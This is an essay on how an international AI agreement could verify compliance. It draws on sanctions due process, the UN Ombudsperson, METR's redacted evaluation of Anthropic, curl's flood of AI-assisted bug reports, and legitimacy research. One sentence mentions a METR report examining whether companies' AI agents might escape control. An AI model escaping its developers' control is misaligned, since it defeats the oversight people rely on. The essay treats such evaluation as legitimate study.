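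The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his comments and kept his assets frozen. He sued again, and in July 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled for him, holding that a court must check whether at least one of the reasons given is specific enough, supported by evidence and sufficient to justify the listing. Most of the reasons in Kadi's case were specific. One was that an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares. But the EU authorities had produced no evidence for any of the reasons, probably because the UN committee had given them none.

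The court also explained how judges should treat evidence that an authority says it cannot show the accused for security reasons. The judges look at the evidence themselves and decide whether those reasons are good. If the reasons are inadequate and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore it. If the reasons are good, the accused might get a summary, and the judges consider how far the secrecy has weakened the defence before deciding how much weight to give the evidence.

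A company accused of breaking an AI agreement could use these judgments only against EU sanctions. They would not help much if the United States stopped chip deliveries to the company or froze its dollars. Even in Europe the remedy was slow, and Kadi's assets stayed frozen for about eleven years until the UN, not a court, ended the freeze.

### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, partly in response to the first Kadi judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, which later included Islamic State. The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. Any person or organisation on the list can apply without a government's help.

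The Ombudsperson first spends four months gathering information from governments and UN bodies, and can extend this by two months. A two-month dialogue with the applicant follows, which may also be extended by two months. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the applicant, usually in person, and hears the answers. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether there is currently enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing.

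Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep the listing or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. Neither happened in the first ten years. The rule reversed the earlier requirement, under which Kadi had needed every member to agree to his removal. He applied to the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012, nine months before his final victory in court.

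By 2021 the process had led to the removal of about 60 people and 28 organisations from the list. Roughly seven in ten completed requests succeeded. The share of listings that were mistakes from the start may be lower, because the test concerns the present and some applicants had cut their links with terrorists since they were listed. People who expected to fail may also have been less likely to apply. Still, such a high rate suggests that governments had kept many names on the list without checking whether the reasons still held.

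The process is weakest in its handling of secret evidence. The Ombudsperson cannot make a government hand over intelligence. About twenty governments have agreed to share classified material with the office, but the office is not allowed to pass it on to the applicant. The Ombudsperson can discuss the substance of an allegation with the applicant but may have to leave out the details the applicant would need to disprove it. The applicant receives the reasons for the decision but not the full report, and governments can ask to have confidential parts of those reasons removed.

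The office is also less independent than a court. Its holders have worked on consultants' contracts, and one of them, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of institutional independence. People on the UN's other sanctions lists, such as the one for North Korea, cannot use the office.

An AI agreement could copy the procedure fairly cheaply, but it would need a shorter timetable. Ten months is already very hard on a terrorism suspect whose bank account is frozen, and a cloud company that could not buy chips for that long might lose most of its customers before anyone cleared it. Governments would also have to let an official they do not control read their intelligence about foreign data centres. About twenty governments have accepted this for terrorism cases, which suggests that it is possible, though not popular.

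### Anthropic's redactions

An accused company wants to see the evidence against it but keep its own secrets from everyone else. Anthropic faced the problem of protecting its secrets in 2026, though it had not been accused of anything. It invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

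METR saw internal surveys, data on training and computing power, and test results for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 staff members. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times. A treaty that limited the pace of AI development would need estimates like this, which satellites could not supply.

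In exchange for the access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose what kind of access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

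Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The concern about helping other developers has merit, because an inspection report that explained how a developer had trained a powerful model with few chips would show others how to evade a limit on training runs. But it is also a convenient reason, because outsiders cannot judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

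As Infobae notes, the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. There is some reason to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this. So an assessor can correct a company's own account even in a heavily redacted assessment, if it has seen the original and is allowed to say that the public account is wrong.

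Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted apart from what it noted. The report examined whether the companies' own AI agents might escape control, a question that perhaps involves fewer trade secrets than how to do research faster.

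A separate agreement that Anthropic announced in October gives METR a stronger position. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned access tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

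In all these arrangements the company chooses its examiner and decides what to keep secret. That may be reasonable for a voluntary study, since Anthropic could have refused METR access. It would be a poor rule for a treaty, because a guilty company could redact the proof. Mowshowitz takes up a suggestion that the US Congress should subpoena the full METR report, which would at least give someone else the decision. A verification body could go further and let the company propose redactions, which an official who had read everything would accept or reject, as the European judges do with intelligence. The body would then state in its published finding whether it relied on evidence that the public could not see.

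The other side in a dispute needs to see more of the evidence than the public does, because it has to argue its case. In the WTO cases about subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, the panels let approved lawyers and experts read the companies' most sensitive figures in secure rooms, on computers with no outside connection. They could use the figures in the case but could not pass them to a competitor. An American developer accused by China would probably want at least this much protection before it opened its training logs.

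The electricity company would not have access to the secure room and has little need for it. A brief notice stating that inspectors had visited its customer, and whether they had found undeclared AI chips, would be enough for it to judge how useful its readings had been.

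## How much work does open participation create?

An official could write the Malaysian electricity company a brief notice in a few minutes, but checking its meter readings, ordering a satellite image and questioning a government might take days. Under open participation, anyone could demand that work by filing a complaint.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time checking on government agencies, and compared two ways of doing so. In a "police patrol", legislators and their staff examine a sample of an agency's decisions for misconduct. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect decisions and object to them, and steps in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that relying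 on them is not neglect.

Legislators on patrol spend their own time, much of it on decisions nobody objects to. An alarm system may take as much work in total, but it appeals to legislators partly because most of that work falls to the people who complain and to the agencies and courts that handle the complaints.

Like Congress, the member governments of an AI agreement could save money on inspectors by inviting the public to report violations. Outsiders would gather the evidence, and the verification body would read it. The body itself would save nothing unless the governments also gave it the staff to respond. The Aarhus governments gave everyone the right to complain but left their committee with two full-time staff.

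Alarms have other weaknesses. Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the people who raise them are by definition affected by the decisions they complain about, and that legislators can help the groups they favour by making it easier for those groups to reach an agency. A rule on who may file a complaint, and how easily, is therefore partly a decision about whose interests count. People can also report only what they notice, so a well-hidden cluster may set off no alarm. Scheduled inspections and chip monitoring would still be needed to look for such clusters.

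### An invented caseload

Nobody knows how many reports an AI verification body would receive, so the figures in this example are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose that anyone may report a violation, that 2,000 reports arrive in a year, and that 1% of them, or 20, are true. Screeners catch 80% of the true reports and mistakenly pass 5% of the false ones. The inspectors then have 16 true leads and 99 false ones, so about one lead in seven is worth having. The general formula is:

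share of leads that are true = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of reports that are true, c is the share of true reports that screeners catch, and f is the share of false reports that they let through. When p is very small, most reports that pass screening are false, even if the screeners are fairly good.

Now suppose only parties may report. They send 40 reports, and 20% are true, because governments have satellites and some reputation to lose. The same screening produces about six true leads and two false ones. Finally, suppose participation is open and someone uses a language model to write 18,000 more false reports.

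| Who reports | Reports | True leads | False leads | Share of leads that are true | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties only | 40 | 6 | 2 | 80% | Less than 1 |
| Anyone | 2,000 | 16 | 99 | 14% | 3 |
| Anyone, plus 18,000 false AI-written reports | 20,000 | 16 | 999 | 1.6% | 26 |

The last column assumes a report takes an hour to screen, a lead takes three days to check, and an employee works 220 days a year, seven and a half hours a day.

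In the second row, open participation yields ten additional true leads for three salaries, which looks like good value. The real gain would probably be smaller, because several true reports might concern the same building. Each false lead also burdens the accused, who must at least take the time to answer a letter. Even so, saving three salaries would not be a good enough reason to turn away the public.

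With the flood, screening would take 26 people instead of three, and they would find no more violations. An organisation like the IAEA, which employs about 2,500 people, could employ that many screeners. Inspections would be scarcer than staff, because the draft superintelligence agreement caps them at 20 a year for any one party. If inspectors could make only 20 visits a year and chose among the leads at random, they would find about three violations a year without the flood and one every three years with it. In practice they would choose more carefully, but tired screeners might miss more than a fifth of the true reports.

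The 18,000 reports could come from a party with a hidden cluster rather than from cranks. That party would have a strong reason to send them and would need only some computing time to do so.

### How a backlog grows

A much smaller excess of work can also do serious damage if it lasts, as it did at Aarhus. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 cases a year pass screening and the body decides 40. The backlog grows by 20 cases a year and reaches 200 after ten years. If the body takes cases in order, someone who files a sound complaint at that point will wait five years for a decision.

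Hiring enough people to decide 60 cases a year would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it, so the same complainant would still wait more than three years. Hiring them at the start would have been much better, because 50% more staff would have prevented any backlog.

### The human rights committees

The UN's human rights committees, groups of independent experts who monitor the main human rights treaties, have a backlog of about the same length. Individuals can complain to most of them if the state concerned has agreed. At the end of 2025 the committees had 1,604 registered complaints pending, more than five times the 306 they had registered that year, according to the United Nations' *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026). Of these, 845 were ready for a decision. Another 616 complaints, not counted in the 1,604, had passed a preliminary check but were waiting for staff to analyse or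 register them.

A cash shortage explains much of the recent trouble. A UN official told the committees' chairs in June 2026 that 40% of their meetings in 2025 and 43% in 2026 had been cancelled because of it, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). But the staffing problem is older. The official said that since 2018 the committees had received approval for more meeting time without the staff to support it.

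The committees also review reports that governments submit on their own conduct. The time needed to clear those reports has almost doubled since 2023, when it averaged two years, and governments are sending far fewer. The official mentioned that this may be because a government sees little point in writing a report that nobody will read for four or five years. A backlog may therefore limit its own growth by discouraging new reports, but the people it discourages will not necessarily be those with the weakest cases. For example, an engineer who would lose their career by reporting a secret cluster has more reason than most to care whether anyone will read the report in time.

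Meritless complaints do not explain this queue. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, found violations in 71 of the 72 complaints whose merits it decided in its latest reporting year, according to figures in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The remaining complaints could be weaker, because the Committee may have chosen simple or repetitive cases to save time. It held two shortened sessions that year instead of three, and reported that no further changes to its working methods could make up for the lack of resources.

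The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, works on a far larger scale. It decided 38,573 applications in 2025 and rejected or struck out 82% of them, according to its *Statistics 2025*. Its *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) put the number pending at 59,800 at the end of October, up 12% since January. But plainly inadmissible cases, which go to single judges, made up only 5,900 of these. About 46,600 were before panels of three, which mainly handle questions the court has already settled in earlier judgments.

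An AI agreement could produce the same pattern. If a party failed to pass the whistleblower law it had promised, hundreds of employees might file correct and nearly identical complaints, and a screener could not fairly reject any of them.

The human rights committees can limit the harm from delay by requesting interim measures, such as a pause on deporting someone until they have decided the case. They did this in more than half of the cases they registered in 2025. An AI verification body could likewise ask a data centre to preserve its logs and leave its chips in place while a complaint is pending. A dishonest operator might ignore the request, but inspectors could then ask why logs were missing.

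### Reports written with AI

Neither the UN committees nor the Strasbourg court publishes a count of complaints written with AI. Academic conferences are receiving more papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 15,700 in 2024 and 21,600 in 2025, but the field was growing anyway, and it is hard to say how much AI writing tools contributed.

A much better record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that has some thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project since founding it nearly thirty years ago, has written a series of posts, including *The pressure* (2026), about how AI has affected the security reports the project receives.

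In 2019 the curl project began paying people who reported security flaws. The programme led to 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. For years over 15% of reports proved genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* counted 32 reports received that year by early May, of which two were genuine and at least six were AI-written junk. Stenberg complained that reports took much less effort to send than to dismiss.

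Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Similar open-source projects that still paid had seen no comparable rise in reports, so money cannot be the whole explanation, though Stenberg suspected it was a large part. Curl's experience is a problem for the proposal to pay AI whistleblowers only after inspectors confirm their allegations. Curl paid for confirmed flaws and still attracted junk, because sending a false report took almost no effort and might earn a reward.

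Reports fell off for a few weeks, then came back in greater numbers even without a reward. The new reports were good, and junk was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although nearly every reporter used AI. A summary of that post on the news aggregator daily.dev says the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15% or 16%. The models had presumably improved, and perhaps the people using them had too.

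This was worse for the maintainers. By May 2026 they were receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. A false report only has to be refuted, but for a true one the team has to fix the bug, find out when it was introduced and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending nearly every day on security reports and worried that colleagues would burn out.

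True reports may therefore be a danger too, alongside the 18,000 false ones in the invented example. Under the draft superintelligence agreement's 16-chip limit, anyone with a language model and enough invoices might accurately report thousands of small firms and university departments that had 20 chips. Inspectors could spend years checking forgotten servers while training continued on a cluster of 29,000 chips.

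Refusing reports because AI helped produce them would still be a mistake. On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's scanning tool, reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the project had rated severe, and the maintainers moved up their next release to fix it.

### Forms and page limits

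The easiest way to reduce the workload is to require more of the person reporting. Since 2014 the European Court of Human Rights has refused, with few exceptions, to examine applications that do not use its form properly, and it allows at most 20 additional pages. In 2025 it disposed of about 8,300 applications administratively, without a judge having to consider them. Some of those applicants probably had a good case but no lawyer to help with the paperwork.

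A completed form used to be some evidence of effort, but a language model can now fill one in within seconds. A length limit still helps, because AI tends to make reports longer. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, mentions one that ran to 736 lines. Asking people whether they used AI helps only briefly. According to the technology news site LWN, curl added such a question to its form and got honest answers for three or four reports.

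It is more useful to ask for something that makes the claim easy to check. Curl's maintainers want each reporter to supply a small program that triggers the flaw, since they would otherwise have to write one themselves. A verification body could ask for a building's coordinates, the dates and the original files. The electricity company could provide all of these in an afternoon, but a cleaner who had overheard two engineers talking could not, even though the cleaner might be the only witness.

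### Fees and deposits

A fee deters poorer people more, whether or not their claims are sound. Britain began charging for employment tribunal claims in 2013, up to a total of £1,200 for a case such as unfair dismissal, and claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly deterred people with weak cases, a larger share of the remaining claims should have succeeded. The Supreme Court, which struck down the fees in 2017, noted that the share had fallen.

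Smaller charges aimed at people who file in bulk might do less harm. IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced a $100 fee per paper for 2026 but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission there. An AI agreement could similarly make the first report free.

Stenberg has so far refused to charge curl's reporters. Handling international payments, refunds and disputes would create more work, and some people with genuine findings would not report them. A deposit that the body returned for any report made in good faith would be fairer, but somebody would have to judge good faith in each of 20,000 reports. A charge also wouldn't stop the most dangerous sender, a government hiding a data centre worth a billion dollars, because 18,000 false reports at $50 each would cost it only $900,000.

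### Accredited reporters

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers". These are organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert, accurate and independent of the platforms. They must publish a yearly account of their reports and can lose their status if too many are wrong. Individuals can still report content, but they cannot become trusted flaggers.

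Under an AI agreement, research groups that map data centres would be obvious candidates for accreditation. Most of them are in the United States and Europe, so China would have reason to object unless it had a say in who was accredited. An electricity company would not qualify, since it may only ever have one thing to report.

When a body has a backlog, giving some reporters priority can exclude the others entirely. In the earlier example, the body receives 60 cases a year and decides 40. If accredited groups had priority and filed 40 of those cases, nobody else would ever get a decision. To prevent this, the body would need to reserve some of its time for cases without priority.

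### Merging similar reports

The UN human rights committees save much work by deciding similar complaints together. At a session in 2025, the Human Rights Committee considered 22 draft decisions covering 51 complaints, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service. UN Geneva's later account gives a total of 66 complaints for the session. The committees' chairs have also recommended handling repetitive cases in writing, with a draft decision taking effect if no member objects.

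This would work well if 500 people all reported the same building, but it wouldn't help with a flood of false reports that each named a different one. It could also miss an important detail in a report that otherwise resembles the rest. If 499 people describe the cooling fans and an electrician also mentions a second hall underground, a clerk who files all 500 reports under "fans" would lose the best evidence.

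### Freedom not to pursue a report

A body that may drop reports without further work can handle almost any number of them. This approach, filtered participation, disadvantages people whose evidence matters but either looks minor or embarrasses someone important.

Curl took an extreme approach in July 2026 by refusing all security reports. The experiment comes across as a success in Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and other posts from that period. The maintainers rested, one person wrote to Stenberg's private address anyway, and no emergency came to light. But the severe flaw did not reach them until six weeks after they reopened. A month's closure would be riskier for an AI verification body, because the suspected Malaysian cluster could complete nearly a third of a large training run in that time.

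A right of appeal can use up much of the time this freedom saves. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* recounts one case, in which curl's maintainers declined to list a very unlikely flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The person who had reported it appealed to MITRE, the non-profit that oversees such disputes. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and agreed with them after more than four months. One such appeal is tolerable, but in the invented flood screeners reject almost 19,000 reports a year, and if one sender in a hundred appealed, the body would have about 190 appeals to handle.

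Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report minor flaws in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws. Inspectors could rarely make reports public, because publishing one about a hidden cluster would warn its owner and might expose the source.

### Penalties for bad faith

Curl also banned people who sent junk, but LWN notes that they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule worked somewhat better, though not well enough to save the rewards programme. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends obviously unfounded ones, after first warning them.

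Any such penalty depends on knowing who sent the report. It would suit companies, which have a reputation and money to lose. If an AI developer repeatedly made false accusations against a competitor, the body could charge it for the wasted work or put its next complaint at the back of the queue. Anonymous engineers would be harder to penalize. The body could let them build up a record under a pseudonym, but someone with one secret to tell will report only once. The threat of punishment might also deter honest people who were unsure of their facts, as most outsiders would be.

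### Screening with AI

AI might also be able to screen a flood of AI-generated reports. In the invented example, software that passed only 0.5% of false reports instead of 5%, while still catching 80% of the true ones, would cut the false leads from 999 to about 100, roughly the number inspectors faced before the flood. Officials would not have to spend 20,000 hours reading the reports.

Curl's experience suggests that current systems might manage part of this. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model examined the program and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The maintainers accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and dismissed the other three as false alarms. After a different AI scan that November, Stenberg (2026) judged that about 11% of its 45 findings were security flaws and 80% were ordinary bugs, while the remaining four were not bugs. The second system was therefore good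 at finding real mistakes but poor at judging whether they mattered. Neither system was screening other people's reports, which is a different task, but a screener's job would mostly be judging what matters.

Senders would adapt too. Anyone with access to a similar model could test a false report on it and rewrite the text until it passed. A true report in clumsy English, or in a language the model handled badly, might fail at the first attempt without its author learning why.

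The body would also find it hard to discover what the software had missed. Only four of the nearly 19,000 rejected reports in the example are true, so an official who reread 200 of them at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any. A better check would be to write test reports modelled on known violations, slip them into the queue and count how many the software rejected.

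## Does wider participation make verification more legitimate?

Sorting thousands of reports might be worthwhile, even if few were true, if it made people more willing to accept the verification body's conclusions. Supporters of wider participation often claim this benefit and call it legitimacy.

### Two meanings and four audiences

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has a right to rule, judged by principles such as justice and democracy. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people believe that it uses its authority properly. A verification body might gain undeserved public confidence by holding well-attended public hearings while quietly ignoring an American computing cluster, and a scrupulous body could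 lose public confidence because of a false rumour.

A right to inspect states usually rests on their consent, which Malaysia would not have given. It could also rest on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Sánchez Castillo-Winckels, in *Observer Participation in International Climate Change Decision Making*, finds support for this principle in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs without unreasonable restrictions. The article argues that this right extends to decisions made in international bodies. It would do little for the Malaysian electricity company, however, because it belongs to citizens rather than companies, and neither Malaysia nor China has ratified the covenant. A court might well also find it reasonable to keep a military data centre's records secret.

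Whether a verification body seems legitimate depends on who is judging it. Suppose inspectors visited an American company's data centre after a tip from a campaign group and published everything they found. The public might be reassured, and a country such as Malaysia would learn more about American AI than it could on its own. But the company would lose its trade secrets to competitors, and the US government might regret having signed the agreement. If the inspectors published nothing, the company and the US government would be content, but everyone else would have to take the inspectors' word for what they saw.

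Governments sometimes accept outside participation. Across 178 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2011, countries were more likely to ratify those that gave outside groups greater access to the parties' meetings. But letting outsiders watch meetings is much less threatening to governments than letting them make accusations, and some governments that had ratified the Aarhus Convention later tried to postpone findings against themselves.

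### Experiments with the public

Most research on belief in legitimacy concerns ordinary people, who are easier to survey than governments. In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) asked how people would judge the UN climate talks if civil society groups took part. They recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and ran three experiments. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) summarises the experiments.

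In the first, people chose five members for their country's delegation, and most picked a fairly even mix of officials and civil society groups. In the second, some people saw a delegation of officials only, while others saw one that also had an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness were almost the same in both cases.

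In the third experiment, the same people learned that the delegation would change. Those who had seen the mixed delegation learned that the outside groups would lose their places the following year, and their ratings fell sharply on all three points. Those who had seen only officials learned that outside groups would join, and their ratings rose. Gampfer, who gives no figures for either effect, treats these results as a case for including civil society, but they seem a better case against removing groups that are already there. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because people who answer the same questions before and after a single change can easily guess what the researchers are looking for.

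*Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?* (Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 932 people in China. Including civil society groups, rather than excluding them, raised respondents' ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. Most respondents still did not prefer these groups to government agencies. Few Chinese civil society groups are independent of the government, so respondents may have imagined something closer to an official body than to Greenpeace.

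People in both studies viewed business less favourably than other outsiders. This is awkward for an AI agreement because chip makers and cloud providers hold some of the best evidence, but their presence may reassure the public least.

### Procedure and results

People might value a good procedure only because they expect it to produce good results. To separate the two, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. Most read a favourable sentence about an international organisation, for instance that the UN held its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then gave their confidence in it on a scale from 0 to 10. A control group answered without reading a sentence. The survey covered the UN's work on conflicts, its work on climate change and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On average, each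 quality raised confidence by a fraction of a point:

| What the sentence described | Procedure or result | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Result | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Benefits shared equally | Result | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Result | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

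A rise of 0.43 is equivalent to about four in ten people each giving a score one point higher. The effects are modest, though a single sentence produced them, and procedure mattered about as much as results.

According to a rival theory, "stealth democracy", most people ignore procedure as long as they get what they want. Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes a test of this theory in which 5,000 people in four West European countries judged imaginary commissions set up by neighbouring local governments. The researchers varied how far each commission overspent, who sat on it, whether it met in public and how it made decisions. People cared about democratic procedure whether or not the commission kept to its budget.

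Other experiments, on cross-border air pollution, found that people in Germany and Britain were less tolerant of poor results when the process had also been poor. People might therefore be more forgiving of a verification body that failed to find a hidden cluster if it had handled the case fairly.

### The participants are harder to please

Organisations that deal with international bodies give a less encouraging answer. Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, call involvement "unproductive" for legitimacy as these organisations perceive it. According to Hanegraaff and Poletti (2017), in *The stakeholder model paradox*, the survey behind this finding covered 300 randomly selected organisations with differing levels of involvement in the UN, the African Union, the Organization of American States and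 the Council of Europe. Organisations with more opportunities to take part did not consider the bodies more democratic. Their opinions depended more on how democratic their home country was and how much influence they thought they had.

This was a survey and not an experiment, so it can't rule out that the most dissatisfied organisations worked hardest to get involved, which would hide a benefit of participation. The public and the participants might differ because someone who reads that a campaign group has joined a delegation may assume that the group has influence, while the group's representative knows from attending whether anybody listened.

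Similarly, if the electricity company sent in its meter readings and heard nothing for a year, it might think less of the verification body than if it had never been invited to report. Sending the company a short notice of what happened to its readings might raise its confidence more than inviting it to an annual conference.

None of this research covered secret, technical inspections. The closest evidence is the part of the 2016 survey about the UN's work on military conflicts, where only the sentences about public meetings and about democracy within countries had a statistically clear effect. The sentence about solving problems effectively did not, but a real effect could have been missed because results for a single subject are less precise than the averages in the table.

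That result is difficult to apply to AI inspections for two reasons. The sentence people read described openness but didn't say that outsiders could submit evidence or demand a review. AI inspectors could also seldom offer the openness it described, since they could hardly discuss a suspected military data centre in public. They could publish how many reports they received, how many they investigated and how long the investigations took, but nobody seems to have tested whether such figures have the same effect.

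Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may hold an organisation to higher standards when it has more authority. That would help to explain why five of the six qualities mattered for the IMF, which has considerable power over its borrowers, and none for the UN climate talks, which have very little. The explanation is tentative, and the survey took place less than a year after the Paris Agreement, when many people may already have made up their minds about the climate talks. If it is correct, an inspectorate that could enter private buildings would have to work harder for the public's confidence than a body that only hosts discussions.

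### Independent knowledge and political bargains

Opinion surveys cannot show whether a verification body deserves confidence. The best argument that wider participation makes it more deserving is that outsiders know things inspectors do not. Without outside participation, the UN's human rights committees would depend heavily on what governments say about themselves, because they have no investigators of their own. *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* (Takata, 2024) identifies making up for this weakness as one of the main benefits of outside participation.

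Outsiders can also expose a deal in which the United States and China each overlook one of the other's clusters. If an analyst could submit satellite images and receive a reasoned answer, the verification body would at least have to explain why it had done nothing.

Bernauer and Betzold (2012), in *Civil society in global environmental governance*, doubt that a lack of information is usually the problem, and argue that weak agreements often result from a lack of political will. The accusations against Sudan support their argument, since no government appears to have requested an inspection even after newspapers published evidence. Exposure makes a bargain more embarrassing, but governments may keep it if they are willing to tolerate the embarrassment.

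### Who can afford to take part?

Bernauer and Betzold also point out that many campaign groups lack democratic legitimacy themselves. Greenpeace, for example, is unelected. A group with an office in Geneva can also attend a hearing there more easily than a group in rural Malaysia can. Developing countries raised a similar objection to unsolicited briefs at the WTO.

Hanegraaff and Poletti collected data on 8,624 outside organisations at UN climate summits and WTO ministerial conferences between 1995 and 2012. About 65% defended interests within a single country. The share representing several countries fell from 51% in 1997 to 42% in 2011, so higher attendance did not make the meetings more global. The share also varied widely between sectors. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, 52% of environmental groups represented interests in more than one country, compared with 22% of manufacturing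 groups.

These figures show only whether a group is domestic, not how wealthy it is. A village association fighting its own government's power station counts as domestic, and so does the Canadian steel industry's lobby. Under an AI agreement, a group that monitored only its own country's data centres would also count as domestic, although it might be more useful than a global campaign with no local knowledge.

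The rules of access can reduce the inequality. The WTO let each organisation bring no more than four people, whereas the climate summits at first set no limit. Greenpeace, Oxfam and similar groups therefore paid for activists from poorer countries to attend the climate summits, though these activists may hesitate to contradict the groups that paid for them. A verification body could avoid that problem by paying for travel and translation itself.

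Written submissions may also help. When the UN committee on racial discrimination held a discussion on racial profiling in 2017, 22 campaign groups and one national human rights institution (a state body with a legal mandate to protect human rights) spoke. When the committee asked for written comments on its draft guidance two years later, 15 groups and nine institutions responded. Takata does not explain the difference, but cost may be a factor, since emailing comments is cheaper than flying to Geneva. Meter readings could also be submitted without anyone travelling.

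### States that never accepted the role of outsiders

A government may also object that it agreed to answer to other governments, not to private groups. The human rights committees faced this objection when they began work. The treaties did not specify what information the committees could use in examining governments' reports. Some members, mainly from the Eastern bloc, opposed using outside sources, and critics considered campaign groups biased against communist and developing countries. Groups could approach members only unofficially, and members did not mention the groups' documents by name when examining reports.

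According to Takata, the groups gradually earned trust during the 1980s, and even Eastern members occasionally relied on their information. The end of the Cold War helped them gain formal recognition from the committees in the 1990s. Governments can therefore come to accept participants they first resented, but in this case it took well over a decade and a change in world politics. Third parties would face similar suspicion at the start of an AI agreement between the United States and China.

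The objection about consent is weaker against a right to submit evidence than against a right to trigger a review. Unless the treaty let outsiders send inspectors into a Chinese building, China could reasonably object that it had never agreed to this. Writing the right into the treaty would settle the question of consent, but China might then refuse to sign.

### A seat for everyone else

Consent is a larger problem for countries outside a two-power agreement. The draft superintelligence agreement would expose them to chip restrictions and even military force without giving them a hearing. Its defenders can answer that every country would benefit if it prevented a catastrophe, and good results count towards legitimacy. But Malaysia could accept that argument and still want a chance to correct the inspectors before an attack on its aluminium works. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson's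 finding that international organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major powers a special say.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly gave governments outside the two powers a new place to ask for a say by setting up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

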